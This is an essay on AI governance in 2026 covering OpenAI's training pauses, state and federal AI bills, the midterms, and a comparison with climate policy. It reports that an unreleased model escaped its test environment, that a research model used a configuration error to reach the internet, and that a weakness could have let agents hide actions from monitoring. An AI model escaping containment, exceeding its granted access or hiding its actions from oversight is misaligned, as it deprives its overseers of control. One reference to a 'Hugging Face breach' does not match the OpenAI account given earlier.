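OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop training quickly. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, and that it moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training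 after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

One advantage of having so few AI developers is speed. No country could shut down its coal industry within days and restart it 11 days later. During its pause, OpenAI also had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found several unknown flaws, which the company says it repaired.

Outsiders had more trouble checking the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

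The pauses were a response to incidents. They did nothing about jobs, and OpenAI had no reason to design them to preserve people's influence. A bank already using an older model to screen loan applications could have continued throughout both pauses. If the repairs made companies more confident in AI agents, the pauses may even have led them to delegate more.

Governments have relied partly on voluntary action too. In June, the president ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework with frontier developers, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). A voluntary arrangement can start quickly because it needs no new law, but a developer can leave it just as quickly if its rivals pull ahead. The arrangement also covers only the companies that build AI, not the employers and agencies that use it.

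### What lawmakers did in 2026

State lawmakers have done more than Congress to regulate AI, and National Law Review expects the laws of states including California and Illinois to remain the standard companies must meet. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed the same year, lets therapists use AI for administrative work but bars AI from making therapeutic decisions.

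The Illinois law does more than the California law to preserve human influence, although it covers only one profession in one state. It regulates the people who use AI and keeps a trained person responsible for the decision. The California law could lead to warnings that a model is dangerous, but a clinic could replace all its therapists without violating it.

A state can regulate AI without a treaty, but even a modest bill may fail if the national government opposes it. A Republican legislator in Utah proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate.

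Congress did little before the election. In September, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. The Senate blocked the bill (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Bipartisan negotiations on AI safety had also stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

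Voters then made AI harder to ignore in the midterms of 3 November. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won both chambers, and the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

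But the election doesn't show that voters wanted to protect their influence. Another law firm's review, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's safety. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so a voter who objected to a noisy data centre nearby could have given the same answer as one who feared for democracy.

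In its first major action after the election, the Senate voted 62–33 on 19 November for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would make large data centres pay for their power and for the grid upgrades they need. One sponsor's office estimated that data centres would contribute about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, around $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).

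The bill, which still needs House approval, would also speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*. It could therefore lower household electricity bills while making it easier to power new data centres. If so, anger about electricity prices might not slow AI down.

Other measures deal with incidents, jobs or competition with China. At the end of November, they stood as follows:

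| Measure | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Under revision | Incidents and catastrophic risks |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Dangerous future models |
| National Workforce Transition Fund | Proposed | Jobs |
| Commerce Department chip rule | Issued | China's access to computing power |

None of these is mainly about people losing influence, but some could help preserve it. The proposed workforce fund would pay for retraining and for grants to help employers keep their staff. Retraining caseworkers as plumbers would protect only their incomes, while a grant that kept them in their jobs making decisions would also preserve the public's ability to do without AI.

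The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest, pausing advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. That could prevent future models from taking over work that today's models can't do, but employers could still make fuller use of the models they already have.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, shows the limits of a law written in response to an incident. It would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would apply only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured tests and systems that a company hasn't offered to others. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so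 the Act might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

A shutdown power could help preserve people's influence, but only where they can manage without the system. The bill would preserve that power but not the staff needed to use it safely. If a hospital had dismissed all its schedulers, shutting down its scheduling AI might harm more patients than it protected, so officials would hesitate to order it.

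These bills also face the ordinary obstacles of American politics. Democrats will have fewer than the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and far fewer than the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. According to National Law Review, bipartisan measures such as chip controls and children's online safety have the best prospects, but neither has much to do with whether people keep control over the institutions around them.

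### The speed of the climate response

Climate diplomacy began fairly quickly. In 1988, governments created the IPCC, and the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. Four years later, countries adopted the UN climate convention, which aimed to prevent dangerous warming but set no binding limits on any country's emissions. The Paris Agreement, under which nearly every country sets its own targets, followed in 2015, 27 years after Hansen's testimony.

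Whether AI policy is moving faster depends on the starting date. Measured from OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, the first bill came two days later, and the Senate passed a bill on data centres within four months. But Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had taken up AI in 2023 and went on to hold nine private forums on it. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, point out that bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data all failed afterwards, despite support from both parties. They blame the secrecy, which they had opposed from the start, though they also report Schumer's claim that Republicans walked away.

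Counting from 2023, when the Senate took up AI, AI policy has moved at roughly the pace of early climate policy. Three years after Hansen's testimony, countries were still negotiating the UN climate convention, and three years after the Senate took up AI, its members were still arguing over what a safety law should contain. The comparison is rough, and the American record on AI looks worse once we consider that a treaty among more than 150 countries is harder to reach than a law in one.

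A quick start was also a poor predictor of later progress. The climate convention took only four years, yet emissions kept rising for decades because countries had agreed on a goal without agreeing on who would give up what. AI laws could follow the same course. Legislators might quickly require companies to report incidents, since few voters would object, and then spend years arguing about whether a profitable company must keep people in charge of its decisions.

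AI may also leave less time for a second attempt. If institutions lose capacity as they delegate to AI, a process as long as the 27-year one for the climate could produce an agreement that nobody could still enforce. The most encouraging events of 2026 were fast because one company could decide alone. OpenAI stopped and restarted training within 11 days, but a government that had replaced its caseworkers with AI might need years to train new ones.
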